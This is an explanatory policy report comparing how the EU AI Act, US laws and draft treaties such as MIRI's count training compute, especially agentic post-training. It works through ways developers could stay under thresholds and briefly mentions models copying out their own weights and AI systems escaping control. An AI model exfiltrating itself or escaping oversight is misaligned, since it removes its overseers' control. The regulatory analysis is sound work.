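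One objection is that companies could split themselves up to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and that such a split would be easy to spot among the handful of well-known AI companies. Existing AI laws help prevent this by counting affiliates' revenue together.

The sample clause counts only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. A company that spent $2 billion on agents for writing software could argue that its product was specialized, so the spending didn't count. The entity trigger therefore still depends on a description of the technology, which a developer can dispute.

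The harder objection is that an entity trigger misses dangerous work by small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They argue that the largest companies would still need separate oversight because new kinds of risk will probably appear there first, but they say they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. This gap already exists for agentic training. The team that trained a software agent for about $2,000 would have to repeat its project 500,000 times in a year to spend $1 billion.

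## The EU AI Act's compute presumption and capability test

The American laws count operations and leave each large developer to define dangerous capabilities for itself. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also has a compute threshold, but uses it as evidence of capability. The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them unless its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, can show otherwise. No other enacted AI law combines a capability definition with a compute count in this way.

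### High-impact capabilities and the presumption

The rules concern general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training used more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play video games is outside the rules even if its training used 10^24 operations. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

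According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online copy of the law, a general-purpose model is one "with systemic risk" in either of two cases:

- it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks"
- the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact

Providers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. If a model copies out its own weights, the Commission counts that as a serious incident.

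High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Unlike President Biden's executive order, the definition lists no dangerous abilities. The Commission expects the level to change over time, so Europe has enacted something close to the moving definition that Maldonado wants for the United States. According to the Act's preamble, the full range of a model's capabilities may be easier to understand after release (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). The Commission may add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the legislators gave it, but had not done so when it wrote the guidelines.

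Under the compute presumption, a provider that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has the extra duties before anyone has tested the model's capabilities.

### The duty to notify

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Developers allocate compute long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists.

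The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run, and it counts everything the provider does to the model afterward, including after release, as part of the same model. A year of agentic training on a released model therefore adds to its existing compute total rather than starting a new one.

In a short notification, the provider gives the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. The notification does not have to indicate whether the model is learning to act on its own.

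Read literally, Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute it used. But until a delegated act adds benchmarks or changes the thresholds, the Commission recognizes only two triggers for notification, the 10^25 FLOP threshold and a separate compute test for companies that modify someone else's model. On this reading, a provider whose 6 × 10^24 FLOP model matched the best in the world would not have to notify the Commission, even though the model had high-impact capabilities. In practice, then, the duty to notify depends on compute, although the Act classifies models by capability.

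### Which operations count

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines never mention reinforcement learning, but the rule covers it because any operation that directly adjusts the weights counts. The compute used to generate private synthetic data (training material that a model wrote) also counts, even for data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

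A model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning, including failed ones, are also model-written training material, so they almost certainly count. The four American texts leave open whether they do.

The Commission lets providers leave out several things:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that do not improve the model, such as red-teaming
- research that contributes only through lessons people learned from it
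- training the teacher model used in distillation
- training helper models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning

Here is an invented plan for a model with 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining data:

| Planned stage | Operations | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 4 × 10^23 | Yes |
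| Fine-tuning on examples | 1 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts at tasks with tools | 1.6 × 10^24 | Almost certainly |
| Reinforcement learning: adjusting the weights | 5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training a reward model | 2 × 10^23 | No |
| Safety tests | 1 × 10^23 | No |

The pretraining figure comes from the rule of thumb that Osogami cites, which the Commission also accepts for some language models. The stages that count add up to 1.1 × 10^25. Without the attempts, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24 and the provider would not have to file a notification.

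Providers may choose how they estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. The true figure behind an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 could therefore be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith might actually use 1.17 × 10^25, and would learn this only by tracking the run.

Nobody outside the company routinely checks these numbers. Samar Ansari, an engineering researcher at the University of Chester, points out that governments that use compute thresholds rely on self-reported figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers cloud companies' billing records the most readily available check, but those records leave out hardware that the developer owns.

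### One provider at 1.1 × 10^25 operations

Suppose the company with this plan finishes its estimate on March 1, 2027, and will start pretraining in April. It has to notify the Commission by March 15. If the deadline ran only from the day the model passed 10^25 operations, it would fall much later, because the model would reach that total about halfway through reinforcement learning, after practicing with tools for some time.

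At this point, the provider has to supply the information showing that its model will exceed the threshold, and the Commission doesn't have to prove anything. If the provider had estimated 9.9 × 10^24 and not notified the Commission, the Commission would have had to discover the model and show that the estimate was wrong. It could then designate the model and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

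The provider thinks its model will be unremarkable, and Article 52 allows it to argue, with its notification, that the model is an exception and will not present systemic risk. Its best argument is that other companies passed 10^26 operations in 2025, so a model trained with about a tenth of that compute is unlikely to match the leading models. It has no model to test yet, so it submits benchmark scores extrapolated from its earlier models.

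The burden of proof is entirely on the provider, and under the guidelines its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The European Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, which helps a provider only 10 percent above it, along with anything else that affects capability. It strongly advises providers to describe their training techniques, the tools they expect the model to use and how much text it can take in at once. Those details could weaken this provider's case, because a forecast based on pretraining alone would probably understate what the model can do after 2.1 × 10^24 operations of practice with tools.

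A provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by promising good safeguards. The Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk, which the provider would have to do anyway, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's extra duties, which apply from the moment its model meets the condition.

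If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end on the day it informs the provider. But if the finished model turns out to be much better than forecast, the provider must notify again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. It can also do so if the original information was substantially incomplete or wrong.

This arrangement deals fairly well with the objection that nobody can know a model's capabilities before training. A forecast matters only if a provider seeks an exemption, and any doubt counts against the provider. OpenAI took a similar approach when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

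A provider that wants an exemption has a reason to present low forecasts and, later, low scores. The Commission can evaluate a finished model itself, but neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies which benchmarks to use, which scaffold to test with or how close to the leading models is close enough. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, and METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest the disagreements could be large.

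It is also unclear how a model leaves the class as its rivals improve. Article 52 mentions a provider's arguments against classification only as part of its notification. It provides for later reassessment of models the Commission has designated, but does not mention reassessment of other models.

### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can designate a model that used fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Here it is the Commission that has to make the case, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy, opens with three measures of scale. The full list, with the criterion on autonomy and tools marked, is:

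- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training, which the Commission may also gauge from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, **its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to**
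- its reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The Commission could therefore designate a modest model because agentic training had made it unusually autonomous. However, the annex sets no minimum level of autonomy, and "the tools it has access to" depends as much on the product around the model as on the model itself.

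Designation will usually come late, because the Commission first has to learn that the model exists, and the provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation. Six months later, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but the burden is then back on the provider to give "objective, detailed and new reasons".

The Commission may hear about such models from outsiders. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other companies' models. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting.

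### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

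The Commission chose a relative limit because a given amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. It expects that few modifications currently reach the limit. Anyone who exceeds it when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and takes on the systemic-risk duties.

One-third of the original compute is a high threshold for agentic training. A company that takes an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and uses 2 × 10^24 to teach it to work alone for hours has no duty to notify, because it has used only one-fifteenth of the original compute. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider should have foreseen changes of this size in its own risk assessment. That is a lot to expect of a provider that doesn't know who will download its model or what they will reward it for. The imitation stage that Song and colleagues ran for software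 repair used about 5 × 10^21 operations, roughly a seventh of even the lowest fallback limit.

The limit also allows companies to divide the work. Suppose two unrelated companies split the plan for the 1.1 × 10^25 model. The first does the pretraining with 8.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The second does the rest of the work that counts, using 2.6 × 10^24 operations, or 31 percent of the first company's total. Neither has to notify, although a single company making the same model would. If one company worked on the other's behalf, the Commission would treat the work as one provider's, and it could designate the finished model in either case.

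### What renaming the method achieves

As under the American laws, a provider gains nothing by relabeling its reinforcement learning, but it can stay below the compute threshold more easily by switching to imitation learning.

The provider in the example could try to use the exclusion for public data by publishing the transcripts of its model's attempts and arguing that its total had fallen to 9.4 × 10^24. This argument looks weak. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public material, but this provider made the data itself. A second company that trained on the published transcripts could properly leave out the compute used to produce them.

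The Act may not cover an agent that a developer keeps in-house, because it exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. That probably includes an agent that maintains a commercial service, but it might not include one that only runs experiments for the company's researchers.

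### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to fine model providers took effect on August 2, 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law in force since July 27 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not this power. The amending law did not change Articles 51 and 52, and the compute threshold remains 10^25 floating-point operations.

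The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and went to developers the Commission has not named. According to Mondaq, the other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

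In October, the Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies. That figure probably refers to the requests about training data, since Mondaq separates these from the safety and security requests and Arab48 does not. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the EU had adequate tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. A request for information does not mean that the Commission has found a violation.

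As of early December 2026, no designation, ruling on a rebuttal or fine under the classification rules appears to have become public, possibly in part because providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. AFP's *ChatGPT Becomes First AI Chatbot To Face Tougher EU Rules* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large service on August 31, but under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which bases designation on the number of users.

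### How the number ages

Ansari objects that the threshold stays fixed while the compute used for leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who defend the threshold in principle, want it raised to 10^26 and reviewed periodically. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no schedule or formula. The Commission may raise or lower it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its threshold but not lower it.

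The right to rebut the presumption makes an outdated threshold less harmful, because providers of ordinary models can contest their classification. They still have to prepare the case, and the Commission has to read it. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare the provider in the example this work, but the Commission would no longer hear about runs like that one before they began.

The threshold can also become too high as developers rely more on the compute a model uses while it works, which neither the threshold nor the American totals include. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The second model could be as capable as the first and still be a factor of ten below the threshold.

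As Ansari describes, Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to stay under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. The Commission's counting rules at least partly address the first three, because a provider must count the compute used for its own fine-tuning and for any existing weights it builds into a new model. They don't address the fourth. If a scaffold turns a small model into a strong agent, the Commission would have to rely on designation, and the company that built the scaffold may not be the model's provider.

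## Draft treaties that cap computation after pretraining

American laws and the EU AI Act add agentic training to a running total of computation, to which pretraining usually contributes much more. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets a separate, much lower limit on training after pretraining. MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

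### What the draft limits

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only the MIRI draft has a fixed limit on post-training. Its text confirms the three figures they list:

- a ban on any training run above 10^24 operations
- a ban on any post-training run above 10^23 operations
- a report and approval before any run above 10^22 operations

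The reporting rule covers post-training too, because the draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

These limits are very low. The ban on training starts at a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 operations. In a post about the limits, MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations would cost around a million dollars. At that price, a developer would need approval for a run costing about $10,000.

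The report would give an authority far more information than any declaration duty now in law requires. Before the run starts, the government concerned must give a new international technical body an estimate of the operations, all the training code and access to all the training data. US and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then both approve the run in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it sees worrying abilities. For agentic training, the code would show what earned a reward and how long the episodes ran, which are the facts an authority would most want.

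The penalties are also much heavier. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by capability, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that capability, so the draft treats any unauthorized development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Member states could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. A dispute over whether a run counted as post-training could have serious consequences.

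Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to the agreement. In an early stage, the United States and China would only notify each other of major training runs above agreed thresholds. This is much closer to an ordinary declaration duty and could use the same limits without the bans.

### A method trigger written as a quantity

The cap on post-training combines a method trigger with a compute trigger, since it applies once a particular stage of training uses more than a set amount of computation. It does not name a technique, so a developer cannot avoid it by calling its reinforcement learning "fine-tuning" or by replacing it with on-policy distillation, which also happens after pretraining.

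The main reason for a separate cap is that powerful models already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, so a treaty could not stop people from using these models, but it could stop people from modifying them heavily.

A single limit of 10^24 operations would work badly for these models. If it included their original training, nobody could legally train them any further. If the count restarted from zero, anyone could train them with almost 10^24 more operations. The table applies both versions of this limit and the draft treaty to a hypothetical open model that used 3 × 10^25 operations before the agreement.

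| Training added to the model | Single limit, original training included | Single limit, count restarted | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 | Banned | Allowed | Allowed without a report |
| 5 × 10^22 | Banned | Allowed | Allowed with approval |
| 5 × 10^23 | Banned | Allowed | Banned |

The separate cap also applies to work that the European rule for modifiers does not cover. A company that used 2 × 10^24 operations for agentic training of this model would not have to notify the European Commission, but it would have used 20 times the MIRI draft's cap.

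But the cap also covers harmless work, for the same reason that it is hard to avoid. Suppose a government wants to teach the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a national language using 50 billion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb that Osogami cites, this takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, so the draft would forbid it, even though the model would learn nothing about acting on its own. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would also count toward the cap. The draft lets the technical body authorize exceptions, for example for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but someone would have to apply for each one.

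The cap is also looser for small models, allowing about 520 billion tokens of further training for a model with 32 billion parameters and about 41 billion for one the size of Llama 3.1. The imitation stage that Song and colleagues ran on a 32-billion-parameter model used about half the amount that requires a report, so an authority relying only on these limits would not learn of it.

### Where pretraining ends

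Scher and colleagues define pretraining as the run that first optimizes a model on large datasets to learn general patterns, "prior to any task- or domain-specific adaptation". Reinforcement learning counts as pretraining if it comes before that adaptation. Post-training covers everything afterward, as well as any training of a model created before the agreement takes effect.

Under that last rule, the date of an existing model determines which stage of training the developer is in, so the developer cannot dispute it. According to the draft's notes, the cap on post-training is meant for these models, but the definition as written also covers new ones, for which the boundary between stages is much easier to move.

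For example, a developer might plan to train a new model with 5 × 10^23 operations on text, then 4 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning across thousands of tasks with tools. If the tasks are all software repairs, the second part looks like adaptation to a domain, and it uses four times the post-training cap. If the developer mixes in web research, spreadsheets and scheduling, it can argue that the model is still learning general patterns, so the whole plan counts as one pretraining run of 9 × 10^23 operations, just under the limit of 10^24. The draft does not define "adaptation", so it offers no clear way to decide. The developer also has a stronger legal case for training the more general agent, which is probably the more worrying one.

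Redrawing the boundary this way gives a developer at most a factor of ten, because the limit on all training still applies. The developer also has to persuade inspectors from two rival governments, and either side can refuse.

Splitting the work into separate runs may be a larger gap. The draft bans "any post-training run" above the cap but does not explain how to add up several runs on the same model. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 operations would each be under the cap and would together reach 9 × 10^23. Inspectors would see these runs because each needs approval, but a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 would reach the same total without any report. An authority could argue that the separate runs were one run, and a negotiated text would need to settle this. The European Commission avoids the problem by counting everything a provider does to a model over its lifetime.

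### Restricted research

A cap on operations is useful only while a given number of operations buys a limited amount of ability. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that would change the exchange rate. The draft covers four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI that would greatly raise its abilities or cut the compute it needs
- ways to train across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or to evade the limits on operations
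- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A research division would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or as controlled, meaning that governments must monitor it. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

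The research rules partly address the objection that developers will redesign their training around the cap, because they also restrict designing methods to evade it. They might also cover cheap imitation, which the limits on operations do not. The method that Shen and colleagues used costs far less than reinforcement learning, which sounds like a dramatic cut in compute, but software repair is arguably a specific application. The research division would have to decide, and researchers might not know in advance whether they could publish.

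The draft also contains an ordinary method trigger. Runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on a list kept by the technical body. MIRI expects the list to consist of methods that existed before the agreement. A new technique would be restricted until officials decided otherwise, as under the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms. Developers would have difficulty evading the rule by renaming a technique because inspectors would check the code.

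These caps don't limit how people use existing agents. The agreement allows existing models to keep running, and a company could put a better scaffold around one without any training run. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing systems were not obviously capable enough for their use alone to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that an AI able to automate AI development would require controls on use as well. One developer's claim that AI led 26 percent of its research and development tasks by August 2026 suggests that their 2025 view is already less secure.

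### Two proposals with much higher limits

Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would ban training above 10^27 operations and regulate it from 10^25. One is *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and his colleagues. The other is by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay arguing against building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The proposals differ greatly despite sharing these thresholds.

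| | MIRI draft | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned above | 10^24 operations | 10^27 operations | 10^27 operations |
| Regulated from | 10^22, by approval | 10^25, by license | 10^25, by reporting |
| Rule for later training | Ban above 10^23 | License for changes that increase capability | Counts toward the total |
| Limit on computing speed | Monitoring above about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second | Ban at 10^19 per second, regulation from 10^17 | Ban at 10^20 per second, reporting from 10^18 |

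A fixed cap of 10^23 operations on post-training would make little sense beside a ban at 10^27, since the cap would be one ten-thousandth of the banned total. *A Narrow Path* instead requires a license, which Koopmanschap and Barten call an "Application License", for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, however few operations it takes. Training a model to work alone for longer would presumably count, whether by reinforcement learning or by imitation. In principle, the requirement covers small teams that use too little compute to reach any threshold.

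The license depends on a capability test, so someone has to measure the model before and after the change. A developer who wanted to avoid the license would benefit from a high first score and a low second one. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model hopes to improve it at something, so without a minimum size of improvement, the rule would cover a firm that taught a chatbot its product catalog.

Aguirre brings in autonomy through legal liability. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence, and that compute is too crude a measure to identify them. Developers and operators of such systems would face strict liability, so victims would not have to prove fault, unless a safety case showed that the system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under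 ordinary rules. A very capable general model that only answered questions could qualify as passive, but it would probably lose that exemption if its developer then gave it extensive agentic training.

This approach is attractive for a declaration duty because it gives the developer a reason to come forward with evidence. But "autonomous" and "general" are matters of degree, and a company would choose the most favorable description of its system. Aguirre also wants courts to be able to halt training that endangers the public, and licenses that start with simple notification and become stricter as capability rises. He suggests that some development is dangerous enough to forbid, including work on systems that can improve themselves autonomously, replicate or escape.

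*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes a disagreement over whether thresholds should count only pretraining or also later training and the compute a model uses when it runs. Aguirre counts all of it. His ban applies to the total computation behind any output, including what the model uses to produce an answer, and his speed limits restrict how fast the model can run. One H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centers, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the speed he would ban corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips working on one system.

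An appendix to Keep the Future Human defines training compute as all the computation in a model's causal history, including the preparation of its data. If another AI produced some of that data, the computation behind that AI counts too, back to the point where a person made a significant change. The total for a student model trained on an agent's transcripts would therefore include the agent's compute, which the European Commission does not count. A team that spent $2,000 on imitation would have to report if its teacher model had used 3 × 10^25 operations. Nobody would need to settle where one stage of training ends and the next begins. But the team may have no way to learn the teacher's total, and people could disagree about how much editing of a transcript counts as significant.

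### Harmless work and the price of caution

The most obvious objection to the MIRI draft is that it would stop a lot of useful work. Developers could no longer train a new general model as large as DeepSeek-V3, and most serious agentic training would exceed the cap on post-training. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they reply that nobody knows how many operations it takes to produce a dangerous system. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

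The drafters would prefer to limit capability directly but, like Cohen and colleagues, think a test of the finished model may come too late. Unlike the ban on long-term planning agents, their threshold applies equally to agents and models that only answer questions.

A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that its training limit is far below the EU and Californian thresholds and might seem extreme to officials. The reader thought legislators had chosen those thresholds for political reasons. MIRI replied that it had focused on the safety analysis. That is partly fair, but the analysis is less thorough for post-training. Scher and colleagues explain why they want a separate cap but give no calculation for 10^23, and they describe all their numbers as guesses that need further study.

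### How quickly the numbers would go out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after three years what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. MIRI suspects that the recent decline has been faster. It expects the agreement to take a year or two to come into force, and it set the limits low partly to allow for that delay.

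After that, the draft relies on the research ban to slow the decline. The technical body would also test models trained under the agreement to measure how much ability a given number of operations produces, and could propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately for 30 days. Either the United States or China could then block the change from becoming permanent. This is quicker than most legislation, but two rivals must agree each time.

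MIRI calls the limits a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 operations are too few to build superintelligence with the methods known before the agreement, and that 10^22 are too few even with methods that researchers develop illegally afterward. The bet looks weakest for post-training. Scher and colleagues warn that a breakthrough that makes much better use of fine-tuning operations would endanger the agreement and might come with little notice. Better agentic training could be such a breakthrough.

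Other proposals rely more on regular revision. A separate draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would use capability tests to adjust a compute limit, lowering it if a new model matched the previous best score with less compute. It rejects tests as the direct trigger for a pause because they cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought of.

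For example, if the best model under a limit of 10^25 operations scored 70 on an agreed set of tests, and another later reached 70 with 4 × 10^24, regulators could lower the limit to 4 × 10^24. No single score would decide whether one company had to file, which weakens the motive to cheat, but some motive remains because a lower limit would restrict every developer's training. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and they do not specify which tests to use.

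Aguirre admits that caps will become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper, and that better algorithms may make them irrelevant. In that case, he expects regulators will need rules based on risk or capability. He defends the caps as a way to gain time.

### Finding small training runs

A low limit also has to be enforceable. A commenter on MIRI's post thought someone might be able to build superintelligence with 10^20 operations, which one H100 could perform in about 27 hours. Inspectors could not prevent that, so the commenter wanted a plan that did not depend on enforcing such a limit.

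The cap on post-training is already hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues would require owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. They chose 16 partly because that many chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, but the same chips would reach the post-training cap in 73 days. MIRI concedes that a threshold of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

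Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites and other methods can mostly detect a facility with 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding it. A facility with 1,000 has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. By the estimates of Scher and colleagues, those 100 chips could reach the post-training cap in about 12 days, starting from a model anyone can download. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that on the order of a million AI chips have no traceable owner.

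For groups this small, Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on mandatory reporting, sales records, sting operations and whistleblowers. They expect registering all the clusters of between 16 and 100 chips to take up to two years. In that time, one cluster of nearly 100 chips could complete about 60 runs at the post-training cap.

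## Five training histories tested against the rules

Each of the rules covered so far comes from a different country, proposal or experiment, so no developer has had to face all of them. To compare them, suppose that one authority could choose any of them and that it regulates five invented developers:

- A, the large agent: a company pretrains a general model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then uses 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning with tools.
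- B, the medium agent: another company does the same with 8 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 operations.
- C, the imitator: a team pretrains a general model with 5 × 10^24 operations, then uses 2 × 10^23 on supervised training with a stronger agent's transcripts.
- D, the game program: a laboratory trains a program to play one game, entirely by reinforcement learning, with 10^22 operations.
- E, the old model with a new scaffold: a developer released a model last year after training it with 6 × 10^24 operations. A software firm now builds better tools and memory around it and lets it retry failed tasks, but does not train it.

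A capability trigger depends on test scores, so assume that A has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, B of 10 and C of 6, and that E has one of 8 hours with its original scaffold and 18 with the new one. D cannot attempt the test because it only plays its game. Assume also that A, B and C finished pretraining before the MIRI treaty took effect, so all their later training is post-training.

The reinforcement learning clause in the table reads, "A developer shall notify the authority before it trains any model by reinforcement learning."

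| Does the rule apply? | A: large agent | B: medium agent | C: imitator | D: game program | E: new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause naming reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Long-term planning definition | Probably | Probably | Disputed | Yes, read literally | Disputed |
| Time horizon of 16 hours or more | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| More than 10^26 operations (American laws) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
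| More than 10^25 operations (EU presumption) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| More than 10^23 operations of post-training (MIRI draft) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All six rules probably apply to the large agent, but for each of the other four histories, some apply and others don't. The planning definition is the hardest to apply. A game program that picks moves in order to win many turns later almost exactly fits its wording, so only the separate condition about capability could exempt it. Whether the imitator fits the definition depends on how a court reads "designed to". The software firm may have built a planner by adding the new scaffold, without training anything.

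The best rule depends on what the authority wants to know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the regulation. If the authority only wants to follow the companies with the largest training runs, the 10^26 threshold works here, since it identifies only A. If it wants to hear about every new general-purpose agent, it needs filings from A, B, C and E. The reinforcement learning clause covers two of these four but also requires an unnecessary filing from the game laboratory. The 16-hour trigger also covers two, and the MIRI limit covers three.

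No single rule covers all four, but a rule that applied when either the MIRI limit or the 16-hour trigger was met would cover them and exclude the game program. That result partly reflects the choice of cases. The same rule would also cover a company that used 1.2 × 10^23 operations to teach a model a national language.

In practice, the old model with its new scaffold would be hard to catch even under the 16-hour trigger. Nobody can learn its score until someone tests the model with the scaffold. The software firm has trained nothing and released no new model, so it may not realize it has anything to report.

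### Small changes that reverse the answers

The results for A and B depend on counting post-training. Heim recommends counting only pretraining, because customers may fine-tune the same base model many times and reporting every version would burden many more companies. If only pretraining counts, A has 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold but above the European one. B has 8 × 10^24, which is below both.

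Heim would account for later improvements when setting the threshold, and suggests regulators could add a safety margin of about a factor of ten. With that margin, the American threshold would be 10^25 and cover A again, and the European threshold would be 10^24 and cover A, B, C and E. Many ordinary models would also exceed the European threshold, including some not trained to act as agents.

A middle position is to count post-training only when there is a lot of it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model. The figure comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its training compute. Error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2 percent reduction before concluding that a model has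 improved. If error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, a 2 percent reduction takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144 times the original compute. They round this 14.4 percent increase up to 15.

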